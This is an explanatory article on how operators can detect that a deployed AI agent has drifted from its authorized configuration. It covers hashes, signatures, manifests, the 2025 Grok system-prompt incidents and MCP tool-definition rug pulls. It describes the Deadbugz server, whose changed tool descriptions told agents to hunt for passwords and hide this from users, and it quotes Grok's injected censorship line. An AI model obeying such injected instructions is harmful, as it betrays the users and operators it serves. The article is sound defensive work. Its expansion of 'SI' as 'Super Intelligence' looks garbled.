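# Detecting when a deployed AI agent is no longer the system that was authorized

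## What is authorized when an AI agent is approved

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling other programs, with limited human supervision. Companies use agents to answer customers, write and deploy code, and sort security alerts. Before an agent starts work, somebody normally decides what it may do, such as which accounts it may access, how much money it may spend, and which cases it must pass to a person. The record of that decision is the agent's authorization, and it covers a particular configuration, meaning everything that determines what the agent does. Configurations often change as providers replace models, engineers edit instructions, and outside developers update tools. Drift is any difference between the running agent and the authorized one, in components or behavior, whether intended or not.

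### The parts of an agent

Suppose an online retailer approves an agent to handle refunds of up to $200. When a customer requests a refund, the agent looks up the order and either sends the money or passes the claim to a clerk. Six parts of the system determine how the agent handles the claim, and each can change after approval.

The model's *weights* are the billions of numbers, fixed during training, that turn incoming text into a prediction of what text comes next. If the retailer moves to a newer version of the model, the new weights may lead the agent to read "arrived damaged" more generously and pay claims it used to pass to the clerk. Total refunds would then rise, even though each refund stayed under $200.

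*Serving software* loads the weights onto processors and generates the text. Its settings include the numerical precision of the weights and the amount of randomness in word choice. To cut costs, an engineer might round every weight from 16 bits to 4. Most answers would probably stay the same, but the agent could decide a borderline claim differently.

The *system prompt* holds the standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message. The retailer's prompt includes a line telling the agent to pay refunds only after the warehouse has logged the return. Someone tidying the text deletes that line, and the agent begins to pay refunds when customers say they have returned an item.

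*Tools* are the programs the agent can call, in this case to look up orders, pay refunds and send email. Suppose the developer of the refund tool adds an option to issue store credit, which the $200 limit does not cover. The agent can now give away more than anyone approved, even though the retailer changed nothing. The model's input also includes a written description of what each tool does, so rewording that description can change the agent's behavior even if the tool's code stays the same.

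*Permissions* are the limits that surrounding systems enforce regardless of the model's output. Suppose a manager raises the payment system's $200 limit to $2,000 for the holiday season and forgets to lower it again. The agent judges claims as before, but a single mistake can now cost up to $2,000 instead of $200.

*Memory* consists of the notes an agent saves in one conversation and reads in later ones. For example, a customer might claim that regular buyers don't have to return goods. If the agent saves the claim as company policy, it could apply it to other customers a month later.

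Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, sort these parts differently, by what an identity document describes. A model identity covers the weights, architecture and training history. An agent identity covers one configured deployment, including its system prompt, persona and tools. A workload identity covers one running process on one machine, and a delegated identity carries authority that a person or organization has granted. Two retailers running the same weights therefore have the same model but different agents. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related vulnerabilities at the level of the configured agent, because an attacker can subvert a prompt, steal a credential or abuse a tool without altering the model. A check on the weights alone would miss changes to the refund agent's prompt, tools, permissions and memory.

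### Why a valid credential does not settle the matter

The refund agent has to log in to the payment system, but a successful login does not prove that it is still the approved agent. The simplest credential is an API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request. Static API keys do not prove identity because anyone who has a key can use it, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). If the retailer's engineers connect the agent to a different model, the payment system still receives the same key and pays out as before. When several agents share a key, it cannot be used to tell them apart either. In survey figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organizations ran agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% treated agents as identities in their own right.

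SPIFFE, a framework for giving cryptographic identities to running programs, supports better credentials. An issuing service checks properties of a program before granting it a short-lived certificate, which is much less useful to steal. But Otsuka and colleagues write that such a certificate "authenticates the container and not the content", where a container is a program packaged with the files it needs. The retailer's container might hold a few hundred lines of code that fetch the system prompt from a database and send customers' messages to a model in another company's data center. The prompt and model can both change while the container stays the same. Shortening the certificate's life to five minutes does not help, because the same program will still renew it after the model has changed.

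OAuth is a widely used standard for delegating access. An access token issued under it can show that its holder may issue refunds for a retailer without recording which model and prompt the retailer tested before granting that permission.

Standards bodies have so far concentrated on credentials. In its August post, NIST calls for each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and entitlements, bound to the identity of the user or system operating it. It favors narrowly scoped credentials that last no longer than the agent needs them, and it warns against relying too heavily on human approval, since people who see too many requests learn to click "allow" without reading. These measures limit who can act and what they can access. One reader commented on the post that even when every identity is known and every authorization is valid, people can lose track of whether the work falls under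 the authority originally granted.

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask what metadata an agent's identity must include, and whether that metadata should be fixed or vary with the task. They also ask whether authorization policies can update when an agent gains access to new tools. These are questions for public comment and set no requirements, but the answers would affect which changes to an agent can be detected. If the refund agent's identity included its model version and a record of its prompt, an edit to either would change the identity, and the payment system could refuse it. If the identity held only a name and an owner, the edit would go unnoticed.

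The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a November talk by Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The center plans a practice guide with worked examples. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers the concept paper, a resource hub and a summary of the comments, and invites further comments. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence". The project will begin with agents inside enterprises and leave aside external agents from untrusted sources. Public-facing agents, such as the refund agent, could follow in a later phase.

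Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the same subject kept coming up at the 127th meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Much of the standards work remains to be done. Otsuka and colleagues rated ten standards, regulations and guidelines for use with agents and judged only one entry, SPIFFE together with a related effort called WIMSE, to be production-ready. They noted that it handles identity but not authorization.

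### Three questions about a changed agent

When people ask whether an agent is "still the same", they may be asking whether its components are the same, whether its behavior is the same, or whether the reasons for approving it still hold. All three answers are yes on the day of approval, which is perhaps why people treat these as one question, but the answers diverge later.

Anyone who can inspect an agent's components can tell whether they are the same, but this doesn't show whether the agent's outcomes have changed. Correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt changes a component but very likely doesn't change any refunds. The refund agent's payouts can also rise while every component stays the same, because customers change what they write. For example, someone may post the exact wording that gets a claim paid on a forum, and hundreds of people may copy it.

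Behavior can be more or less similar. Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so even the approved agent will not always give the same answer twice, and a comparison needs a measure of distance and a tolerance. In *Agent Identity Evals*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) describe an agent at each time t by a set of attributes. They define its identity as the attributes for which d(aₜ, aₜ′) ≤ ε for every pair of times t and t′ in the period under study, where d is the distance between two descriptions and ε is the tolerance. Whoever applies the definition chooses the attributes, distance, tolerance and period. That seems right, since for the refund agent, the share of claims paid without a logged return should matter a great deal and its tone of voice hardly at all.

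An operator worried about drift also needs to compare the running agent with the authorized one, not with last month's. Persistence, one of the five measures that Perrier and Bennett propose, can miss gradual drift because it compares consecutive snapshots of what an agent reports about its identity and goals. For each consecutive pair, it divides the distance between the two snapshots by the largest distance between any two in the series, and subtracts the result from 1. The score is the average over all pairs. If eleven monthly snapshots show an agent moving the same distance in the same direction every month, each step is a tenth of the total, so the score is 0.9, close to the maximum of 1, although the agent has ended far from where it began. With only two snapshots, one before an update and one after, almost any difference gives a score near zero, because that difference is also the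 largest in the series. In their experiments, Perrier and Bennett also measured distance from the initial description, and found that similarity to it fell as the interactions went on. Self-descriptions can also fail to reflect a change in behavior. The refund agent could go on describing itself as a careful assistant with a $200 limit after a change of model had doubled its payouts.

The reasons for an approval can stop holding even if the agent doesn't change. Suppose the retailer approved the agent in March because it had made few errors on 500 past claims, the average claim was $35, and a clerk reviewed every tenth refund. In September the retailer starts selling phones, and the clerk leaves. The agent has the same components and would treat any given claim as it did in March, but two of the three reasons for trusting it no longer hold. Conversely, a new model that makes fewer errors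 on the same 500 claims behaves differently but may still satisfy every reason the retailer had. Inspecting the agent can't settle whether the reasons still hold unless someone wrote them down at the start. If they no longer hold, the agent needs re-authorization, a new decision on whether it may continue to act.

### Hashes and signatures

Checks on components mostly rest on two tools from cryptography. One is the hash, a short number that a program computes from a file and that changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whether the file is a one-line prompt or several hundred gigabytes of weights. The same file always gives the same hash. Two different files could in principle share a hash, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair for SHA-256. The retailer can therefore store the prompt's hash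 on the day of the approval, hash the prompt again later, and compare the two.

A hash mismatch shows that the file has changed but not whether someone deleted a comma or the rule about returns. A match confirms only that the hashed file is unchanged, and the agent may have loaded a different file.

Someone who can edit the prompt may also be able to edit the stored hash. Digital signatures address this problem. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a linked public key, which anyone may have. Software uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature belongs to exactly that hash. Forging a signature without the private key is infeasible. An operator can also sign a manifest, which lists the hash or version of each of an agent's components. The refund agent's manifest might cover its weights, serving settings,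 system prompt, tool definitions and payment limit. The signature shows who vouched for the manifest and that it has not changed since. It does not show that the signer judged well. It also does not expire on its own, so the manifest needs a date or version number to keep someone from passing off last year's as current.

### Four methods, and who can use them

*Hashing of components* compares the running agent's files and settings with those in the manifest. It is exact and takes little compute, and it detects trivial edits as readily as serious ones.

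*Model fingerprinting* is a way to infer from a model's outputs which model produced them, or whether the model has changed. The tester sends chosen prompts, collects many answers and compares them statistically with earlier ones. The result is a probability, so the method can raise false alarms and miss real changes.

In a *behavioral regression test*, the operator runs a fixed set of tasks on the old and new versions and looks for differences. For the refund agent, the 500 past claims would be a natural set. This test gives the most direct evidence about behavior, but only for the kinds of cases in the set.

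*Remote attestation* gives a distant party a hardware-signed report of what software a machine has loaded. A plain hash is weaker evidence because it could have been computed from a file the machine never ran. The person checking the report still needs to know which software to expect and to trust the hardware maker.

Which of these an operator can use depends largely on where the model runs. An operator who hosts the model can hash the weights, read the serving settings, and record when either changes. An operator who rents the model sends text to an endpoint, a network address where a provider serves a named model, and receives text back, sometimes with the probabilities the model assigned to its words. The provider can replace the weights, lower their precision, or add its own instructions while keeping the same model name, and the renter has no files to inspect.

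A retailer that rents its model still writes the system prompt, sets the payment limit and usually stores the agent's memory, and it can hash all three. It can also save the tool descriptions it approved and compare them with the ones it receives today, but it can't inspect the code behind a tool on someone else's server, just as it can't inspect the model's weights. To check the model itself, it has to rely on fingerprinting, its own regression tests, or an attestation report if the provider offers one.

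## An edited system prompt: the Grok incidents of 2025

Three times in 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, ran on the social network X with instructions that xAI afterwards disowned. Grok posts a public reply when someone on X tags it. xAI runs the model and writes its system prompt, so it could inspect every component and should have been well placed to notice drift. The instructions got in by a different route each time, and a check that would have stopped one would have missed another.

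### What happened in February, May and July

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February. That weekend, users asked it who spreads the most misinformation, with a "Think" setting that displays the model's reasoning before its answer. The reasoning mentioned an instruction not to name Musk or Donald Trump, according to *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions*, a TechCrunch article. Screenshots in VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* show the line itself: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, blamed a former OpenAI employee who had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", as Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports. xAI removed the line once users had pointed it out. Grok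 was naming Trump again by Sunday morning, according to AINews' *Grok 3 Briefly Censored Mentions of Trump and Musk, xAI Reverses Change*, so users saw the effect for a day or two at most.

The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) gives a second account of the same edit. It reports that xAI's review process missed the change before a larger update went live. The two accounts could both be true if the employee asked nobody and reviewers then missed the line when they checked the larger update.

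According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, someone changed Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May so that it would give a particular response on a political topic. xAI said the change circumvented its code review, but the statement doesn't name the person or quote the text. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that people who asked about a baseball player's salary or the many names of HBO's streaming service received remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, was the first to document the pattern, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The pattern lasted "a few hours", according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*, and xAI restored the earlier prompt.

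The July incident involved two changes. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI updated Grok's public instructions to tell it to assume that media viewpoints are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Then, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, a separate update to code upstream of the bot began appending retired instructions to its prompt. By the next day, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler".

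xAI blamed the code update and no individual. Its statement, which the web page *Groks instructies* reposts, says that staff noticed bad responses on Tuesday morning and disabled the bot at 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update. To find the cause, they removed parts of the text and ran experiments to see what changed. They traced the behavior to three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human". Together, xAI concluded, these lines made the bot echo whatever the thread already contained, hate speech included.

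The statement calls the cause independent of the underlying model. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* quotes a 12 July post in which Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model. The two explanations are more compatible than they seem, because instructions can bring out behavior that the weights already make likely. The same three lines might have done little harm on another model. If so, approval of a prompt for one model is little evidence of how the prompt will work with the next.

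### If Grok had been an agent with tools

Grok could only search for information and post replies on X, so its worst output was a public post that embarrassed xAI and offended readers, but that X could delete. An agent with tools could have acted on its altered instructions for the same 16 hours. If the retailer's refund agent had received the July lines, which gave too much weight to what users had already written, it might have accepted customers' claims about what the store owed them. Switching it off on Tuesday afternoon would have stopped further refunds but would not have recovered the money already paid.

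Limits outside the prompt would have reduced the damage. Tesla began putting Grok in new cars within days of the July outburst, but according to Engadget's *Great, Grok is in cars now too*, the chatbot could only answer questions and had no control over the car's functions. Even a badly altered prompt could not have made that version of Grok operate the car. The refund agent's $200 limit would likewise hold if the agent's prompt were altered.

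### What the public repository shows

After the May incident, xAI said it would make three changes. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site that stores code along with its history of changes, and invite comments on every edit. It would add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review. It would also have a team watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed.

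Publishing its prompts went somewhat beyond what xAI had offered before. In February, Babuschkin had said he was glad the company kept its prompts open, but The Decoder pointed out that the prompt included an instruction never to display it. DiResta's *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* had called for visible system prompts with version histories just before xAI announced its plan. In an update, she welcomed the plan but warned that it might be "transparency theater that ends quickly if it embarrasses Elon".

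xAI kept changing Grok's prompts after the July incident. In mid-July it published fixes, including a line telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, found another fix for a related problem in a separate file. Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) records that by November the repository held prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and a feature that explains posts, as well as "prefix" prompts that xAI injects when outside developers pay to use its models.

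xAI, now called SpaceXAI, then stopped updating the prompt repository. Its GitHub page dates the last change to 18 November 2025, while other repositories on the page have changes as late as 10 September 2026. The company released a new flagship model, Grok 4.6, in August 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026). It is much more likely that the public files are out of date than that the new model runs on prompts from the previous November. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a directory entry for the repository, describes it as "actively updated" but also rates it inactive.

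Even when xAI was updating the repository, the files did not reliably show what was running. Willison reports in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending the politically correct, which xAI blamed for the July incident, appears nowhere in the history of its published prompts. He attributed the gap to a manual process and urged xAI to have the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. That would keep the published copy current, but outsiders would still have to trust that xAI's servers load the same file.

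Other companies publish less or leave gaps. The Future of Life Institute found no published system prompts for the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Anthropic has published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024 and logs its changes to them, but it leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools. In 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. The EU's code of practice for AI asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model. Such a report records the prompt as it stood when the company wrote the report, but Grok's prompt changed at least twice within a few days in July.

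### Would a hash have caught the edits?

The obvious remedy is to record a hash of every prompt that passes review and compare it with the hash of the prompt the bot loads. If they differ, the bot keeps its old prompt or refuses to start.

In the May incident, someone edited the prompt outside review, so the new text would have had no approved hash. This check could have rejected it at 3:15 a.m. without anyone having to notice the bot's behavior. Reviewers would need to sign the list of approved hashes so that whoever got around the review could not add to it. The check would also need to cover whichever prompt was edited. Landymore's *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* reports that Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, suspected the instructions had gone to a second model, which searches the web and X and passes Grok a "Post Analysis". xAI's statement mentions only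 the bot's prompt. If Fraser was right, the hash of Grok's own system prompt would have matched the approved one all day, and a check on that prompt alone would have missed the edit.

Whether the comparison would have blocked the February edit depends on which account is correct. If the employee pushed the line without anyone's approval, the comparison would have blocked it. If a reviewer approved a larger update without noticing the line, the approved hash would have included the line, and the comparison would have passed. The second account seems more specific about how the line went live, so the February edit was probably approved, and a hash cannot catch approved edits. It certainly could not have caught the public edit of the July weekend, which xAI made deliberately and never called unauthorized. To stop a harmful edit of this kind, a reviewer has to see the changed lines separately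 from the rest of the prompt, and somebody has to test how the bot behaves with them. Asking the bot one question about misinformation on X would have exposed the February line.

The hash comparison would also have missed the block of retired instructions that xAI blamed for July, but for a different reason. It covers the stored prompt, while the model receives an assembled one. xAI's published files are templates made up of fixed text, blanks and conditions. When a user tags a bot of this kind, a program fills in the blanks with details such as the date and includes or drops sections according to the conditions. It then adds the thread that the bot is answering, along with any text that other code supplies, and sends the result to the model. On 7 July the retired instructions entered during assembly, so the stored file could have stayed the same, with a matching hash, for all 16 hours.

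Hashing the code as well would have revealed the update, but software companies change such code routinely. If someone at xAI approved this update as an ordinary code change, the new code's hash would have been on the approved list too. xAI says it tests the bot before releasing changes but does not say whether it tested this update.

A better check would examine the assembled prompt just before it reaches the model. The operator can have a separate program fill in the approved template with the details recorded for that request and compare the result with the assembled prompt. A single hash of the whole text won't work, because the date and the users' posts differ between requests. The retired instructions were in neither the template nor any user's post, so this comparison would have found a mismatch on the first request after the update. It would not make the users' posts any safer, since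 they are supposed to vary and anyone can write them.

### Why users noticed first

X users were the first to spot both the February and the May problems, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. xAI says its own staff observed the bad responses in July, though it also says feedback from X users significantly helped its monitoring. No published check flagged any of the three incidents.

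The repository did help reporters in July. On the 7th, before the worst posts, The Verge's article *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* quoted the weekend edit and cautioned that xAI might also have made unpublished changes. The next morning, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quoted an outside expert who traced Grok's more conservative answers to the published edit. The expert may well have been right about those answers, but by then the retired instructions had been live for almost nine hours, and nobody could have found them by reading the public files.

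Users may miss a change or have little reason to report it. In May and July, Grok's replies were public and outrageous enough for users to notice. The February edit only removed two names from an answer, and people recognized it as an instruction because the "Think" setting displayed the model's reasoning. In April 2025 The Decoder found that Grok 2 and Grok 3 no longer named Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation, although xAI reportedly said that the prompt had not changed. If so, a prompt hash would have matched, and only someone who had asked the same question before and kept the answer could have seen the shift. A refund agent's conversations are private, and a customer who receives money by mistake has little reason to report it, so the agent's operator needs regular regression tests.

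Behavior alone also gives little indication of the cause. In May, when people asked Grok why it kept bringing up South Africa, it produced output described as its verbatim instructions. Zeynep Tufekci, the Princeton professor who shared them, warned that the model might have made them up. In July, xAI's engineers had to experiment to find the three lines. With a saved copy of each assembled prompt, they could have compared Monday evening's with Tuesday morning's to see which instructions were new. They would still have needed the experiments to learn which of the new instructions caused the harm.

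## Tools that change after approval: hashed and signed tool definitions

xAI wrote Grok's prompt itself and kept it on its own servers. An agent with tools also takes in text from outside developers, who can change it without touching anything the operator owns. The retailer's refund agent might use a payment company's tool to send money and a courier's tool to track parcels. Each comes with a written description, which its developer can rewrite after the retailer has approved the agent. Hashes and signatures detect such rewriting reliably if the operator hashes the right text. They give no information about the code that runs on the developer's server.

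### How an agent finds and calls a tool

Agents commonly connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalog of 38 threats to systems that use the protocol, calls it the de facto standard. In July 2026 the project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

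The host is the application that contains the model. Inside the host, a client manages the connection to a server, the program that offers the tools. The client fetches a definition of each tool from the server, and the host adds these definitions to the model's input along with the user's request. If the model's output names a tool and supplies inputs for it, the client passes the tool's name and inputs to the server, which runs the tool's code and sends back a result.

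The model selects a tool from its name, description and list of accepted inputs, which arrive as ordinary text beside the system prompt. It never receives the tool's code. If the refund tool's description ends with "use only after the warehouse has logged the return", the model will usually wait for the log entry, but without those words it may not. The description can also be inaccurate. MCProspero's *RFC 001* (2026), a post by a company that runs an MCP server, cites a study of 10,240 servers in which about 13% had descriptions that differed significantly from what the code did.

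A tool's description can contain instructions unrelated to that tool. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out that a malicious server can use such descriptions to influence a model before the agent calls any of the server's tools. Asking a person to approve each call comes too late to prevent this, because the description is already in the model's context.

### Deadbugz: a server that changed after three calls

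Whoever runs an MCP server can return one tool definition on the day of approval and a different one, under the same name, a month later. Security researchers call this a rug pull when the change is malicious. Security researcher Nasser Ali Alzahrani, quoted by Mello, says that "the approval references a definition that no longer exists."

*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a real case that the security company Pillar disclosed in August. A server called productivity-suite offered one tool for formatting text and another for summarizing it, and both worked normally at first. After a client had made three ordinary tool calls, the server began returning different tool descriptions, which contained instructions for the agent to search the user's machine for passwords and access keys and to hide the search from the user. A reviewer who tried each tool once would have made only two calls and seen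 nothing wrong.

Someone had used a single GitHub account to open 23 pull requests (suggested code changes) within 74 minutes on 10 August, proposing to add the server to other people's projects. Pillar confirmed the switch by sending the live server harmless text, so the mechanism worked. None of the projects had merged the change when Pillar reviewed them, and there was no known theft.

The server's code contained the harmful descriptions from the start and did not change at the third call, so a hash of the code would have matched before and after. Hashing the tool definitions would have revealed the switch the next time the client requested them.

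### Hashing a definition, step by step

To detect a change like this, the retailer has to record exactly what it approved. It begins by putting the definition in a standard form. A server can send the same definition twice with the fields in a different order or with extra line breaks, and the two copies would have different hashes. A published convention, RFC 8785, removes such differences by sorting the field names, deleting the spaces between items and writing numbers in one fixed way. *SPEC Tool Signing v1*, a specification for signing tool definitions, uses this convention. In standard form, a short definition of the refund tool is a single line:

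```
{"description":"Refund an order after its return is logged.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"amount":{"maximum":200,"type":"number"}},"type":"object"},"name":"refund"}
```

The retailer computes the SHA-256 hash of this line. Suppose that a month later the server returns the definition with only `"maximum":200` changed to `"maximum":2000`. This one-character edit produces a very different 64-character hash, since any edit flips about half of the hash's 256 bits on average. The name and description are unchanged, so a person who checked only those would miss the edit. To find which field changed, the retailer also needs the approved text to compare with the new version.

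The developer signs the hash so the retailer can confirm who issued the definition and that nobody altered it on the way. The signature is stored in a field of the definition, so both sides remove that field before hashing, because otherwise the signature would have to cover itself. A developer who turns malicious can still put a valid signature on a harmful definition, so the retailer also needs its own record of what it approved.

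The agent's manifest records the approved hash, the full text, the server's address, the approval date and the approver's name. The retailer signs the manifest and stores it where neither the agent nor the tool's developer can change it. Every time the client fetches the list of tools, it converts each definition to the standard form, hashes it and compares the result with the manifest before any of the text reaches the model. If the hashes differ, the client withholds the new definition. A client that compared hashes only at installation would have missed Deadbugz.

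Finally, the retailer logs each change, accepted or not, in a file that programs can add to but not edit. A common design includes in each entry a hash that depends on all earlier entries: hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ), where rₙ is the new record, H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". Altering a record changes its hash and every later one. Somebody who controls the whole log could recompute these hashes, so the retailer should regularly give the latest one to an outsider such as its auditor. If a refund is disputed, the retailer can then use the log to check which description the agent had on the day of the refund.

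A hash check detects changes only in what was hashed. In jkelly-dev1's *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal project that tests this on real MCP servers, a hash of what the approval dialog showed caught 1 of 8 changes. Eight changes chosen by one developer don't give a reliable rate, but the same gap can occur wherever the model receives fields that the dialog leaves out. Deadbugz also placed its instructions in prompts that the server offered separately from its tools, which a hash of the tool list would not cover. In MCPoison, the change was to the command that starts a server. Herkos' *Rug-pull after approval* says that the Herkos scanner would miss this change because it compares only descriptions, and that a Trail of Bits program checks the command as well.

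### Signed versions and renewed consent: the ETDI proposal

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes building these checks into MCP. Under its Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, a developer signs each definition, gives it a version number, and lists the permissions the tool needs. Any change to the definition requires a new signed version.

When a client receives a definition, it verifies the signature and rejects the tool if the signature is invalid. It then looks up the version that the user last approved. If the received definition has a higher version number, the client asks the user for approval again. If the number is the same but the hash differs, it logs suspected tampering and also asks for approval. If the number is lower, the client logs a warning, and its operator's policy determines whether to allow the tool. After approval, the client stores the new version, hash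 and permissions.

Two of these choices look too lenient. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so a client should refuse it unless someone has deliberately rolled back to it. And if definitions are supposed to be immutable, a changed definition under an old version number is a violation, and blocking it would be safer than asking a user who may click "yes".

Bhatt and colleagues describe a wallpaper tool whose developer later changes the code on the server so that it also searches the user's documents for financial information. The developer keeps the name and version number to avoid a new request for approval. ETDI's hash might not detect this change. A tool's definition can include a hash of its API contract, which formally describes the requests the tool accepts and the responses it gives, but the altered code could follow the same contract. The separate limits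 on permissions would be more likely to stop the tool, if the host enforces them and never gave the tool access to documents.

Bhatt and colleagues have published code to show that ETDI is feasible, but they do not report how many attacks it stops or how often it interrupts users. They acknowledge that checking signatures and policies adds delay, that developers would have to protect their signing keys, and that the scheme needs wide adoption to be useful.

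### What MCP and its clients do in late 2026

The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification dates from 28 July 2026, and the MCP blog gives 30 March 2027 as the target for the next one. The specification's *Tools* page (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists the fields of a tool definition as name, title, description, icons, input schema, output schema and annotations, with no field for a version, a hash or a signature. A server's set of tools may change over time, and nothing on the page requires a client to ask for consent again when it does.

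A server that supports change notices should send one when its tool list changes, but only to clients that have subscribed. The notice helps honest developers more than it protects users, because a malicious server can choose not to send it. The specification also forbids servers to vary the list as a side effect of a client's other requests, but such a rule does little to stop a hostile server. Deadbugz arguably broke that rule two weeks after its publication.

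The Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes for the July version contains nothing on hashing or signing tool definitions. It does recommend that servers return tools in a consistent order so that clients can reuse stored lists. A consistent order also makes a whole list easier to hash. The previous version, Model Context Protocol (2025), required hosts to obtain a user's explicit consent before invoking any tool. But consenting to a call is different from consenting to a new description, which the model has already received by then.

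One proposal to close the gap, SEP-1766, would have clients accept only tool definitions with approved hashes. It was still open on 1 May 2026, according to *ADR-004*, a design note for MCP Hangar, a program that manages MCP servers. The note records the developers' decision to implement the proposal early. Another proposal, a non-binding Internet-Draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), has sections on signing tool definitions, storing approved ones and detecting rug pulls.

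Clients have not solved the problem of changing tool definitions on their own. In a March post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) wrote that most clients trust any server that has been installed and make no finer distinctions. MCProspero reported the same month that most clients did not handle change notices. In August, Fogel was still urging client makers to store a fingerprint of each approved definition and ask for approval again when it changed. Zuplo, which sells a gateway that sits between agents and MCP servers, calls automatic blocking of changed definitions the right direction but acknowledges that its product does not yet do it. Unless a client's documentation describes stricter checks, an operator should assume that approval is tied to the tool's name and remains in effect when the description changes.

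### Signing weights and listing an agent's powers

The same procedure works for the other files in an agent's configuration, including the model's weights. A large model's weights usually fill many files, so the developer hashes each one, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it. The operator recomputes the hashes before loading the model. The files need no standard form, because an exact copy has the same bytes. At one gigabyte per second, hashing 400 gigabytes takes almost seven minutes, so an operator would do it when the model loads and not at every request. Rounding the weights to lower precision changes the hashes, so whoever does the rounding has to issue a new manifest.

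A signature on a model's weights does not show how they were produced. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) cite AIBoMGen, a system that creates a signed record during training, covering the datasets, the software environment and evidence that the files are intact. This record is a bill of materials, the software industry's term for a list of a product's components. Dutta and Moharir argue that an agent also needs a list of what it may do.

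The AgentRiskBOM format records an agent's tools, permissions, autonomy, memory, credentials, approval rules and logging in typed fields, each of which accepts only a defined kind of value, so a program can compare two versions and report what kind of change occurred. If the refund tool gains an option to issue store credit, the comparison can show that the tool's permissions have grown, whereas a plain hash shows only that something changed. A reviewer would rank that growth well above new wording in the parcel tracker. The software also calculates a risk score from the agent's autonomy, its most dangerous tool, the sensitivity of its data, its outside connections, how long it keeps memories, and weaknesses in oversight such as missing approval steps.

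Dutta and Moharir described 13 open-source agents in this format. To test whether it exposes drift, they made 33 changes to the descriptions, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step, turning off logging or switching the model's provider. The software found all 33 and assigned each to the correct type. Finding them all is unsurprising, because every change was to a field that the software compares. Dutta and Moharir limit their claim to changes that the format represents, and they do not report a false-alarm rate.

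The AgentRiskBOM paper also compares its format with older bills of materials on 16 features. AgentRiskBOM covered 14, and the older formats each covered 1 or 2. Most of the features concern what an agent may do, which the older formats were never meant to record, so the gap mainly reflects the formats' different purposes.

The risk scores are less dependable than the change reports. When Dutta and Moharir scored the agents with a second formula, the two rankings were broadly similar, with a correlation of 0.73, but the formulas gave an agent the same risk label only 46% of the time. If a "High" label triggered human review, which agents were reviewed would depend heavily on the formula. Dutta and Moharir recommend using the score to decide what to look at first, not as a certificate.

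Grading changes by type also works poorly for text. AgentRiskBOM stores prompts as hashes to spare companies from disclosing them, so a deleted rule and a corrected spelling mistake would appear as the same type of change.

### Code behind an unchanged description

Even a complete manifest depends on what developers disclose about their tools. In 2025 a counterfeit package called postmark-mcp attracted users before an update made it secretly copy outgoing emails, as Fogel recounts. An email tool can start copying emails without any change to its name, description or inputs, so it could pass every check on its definition.

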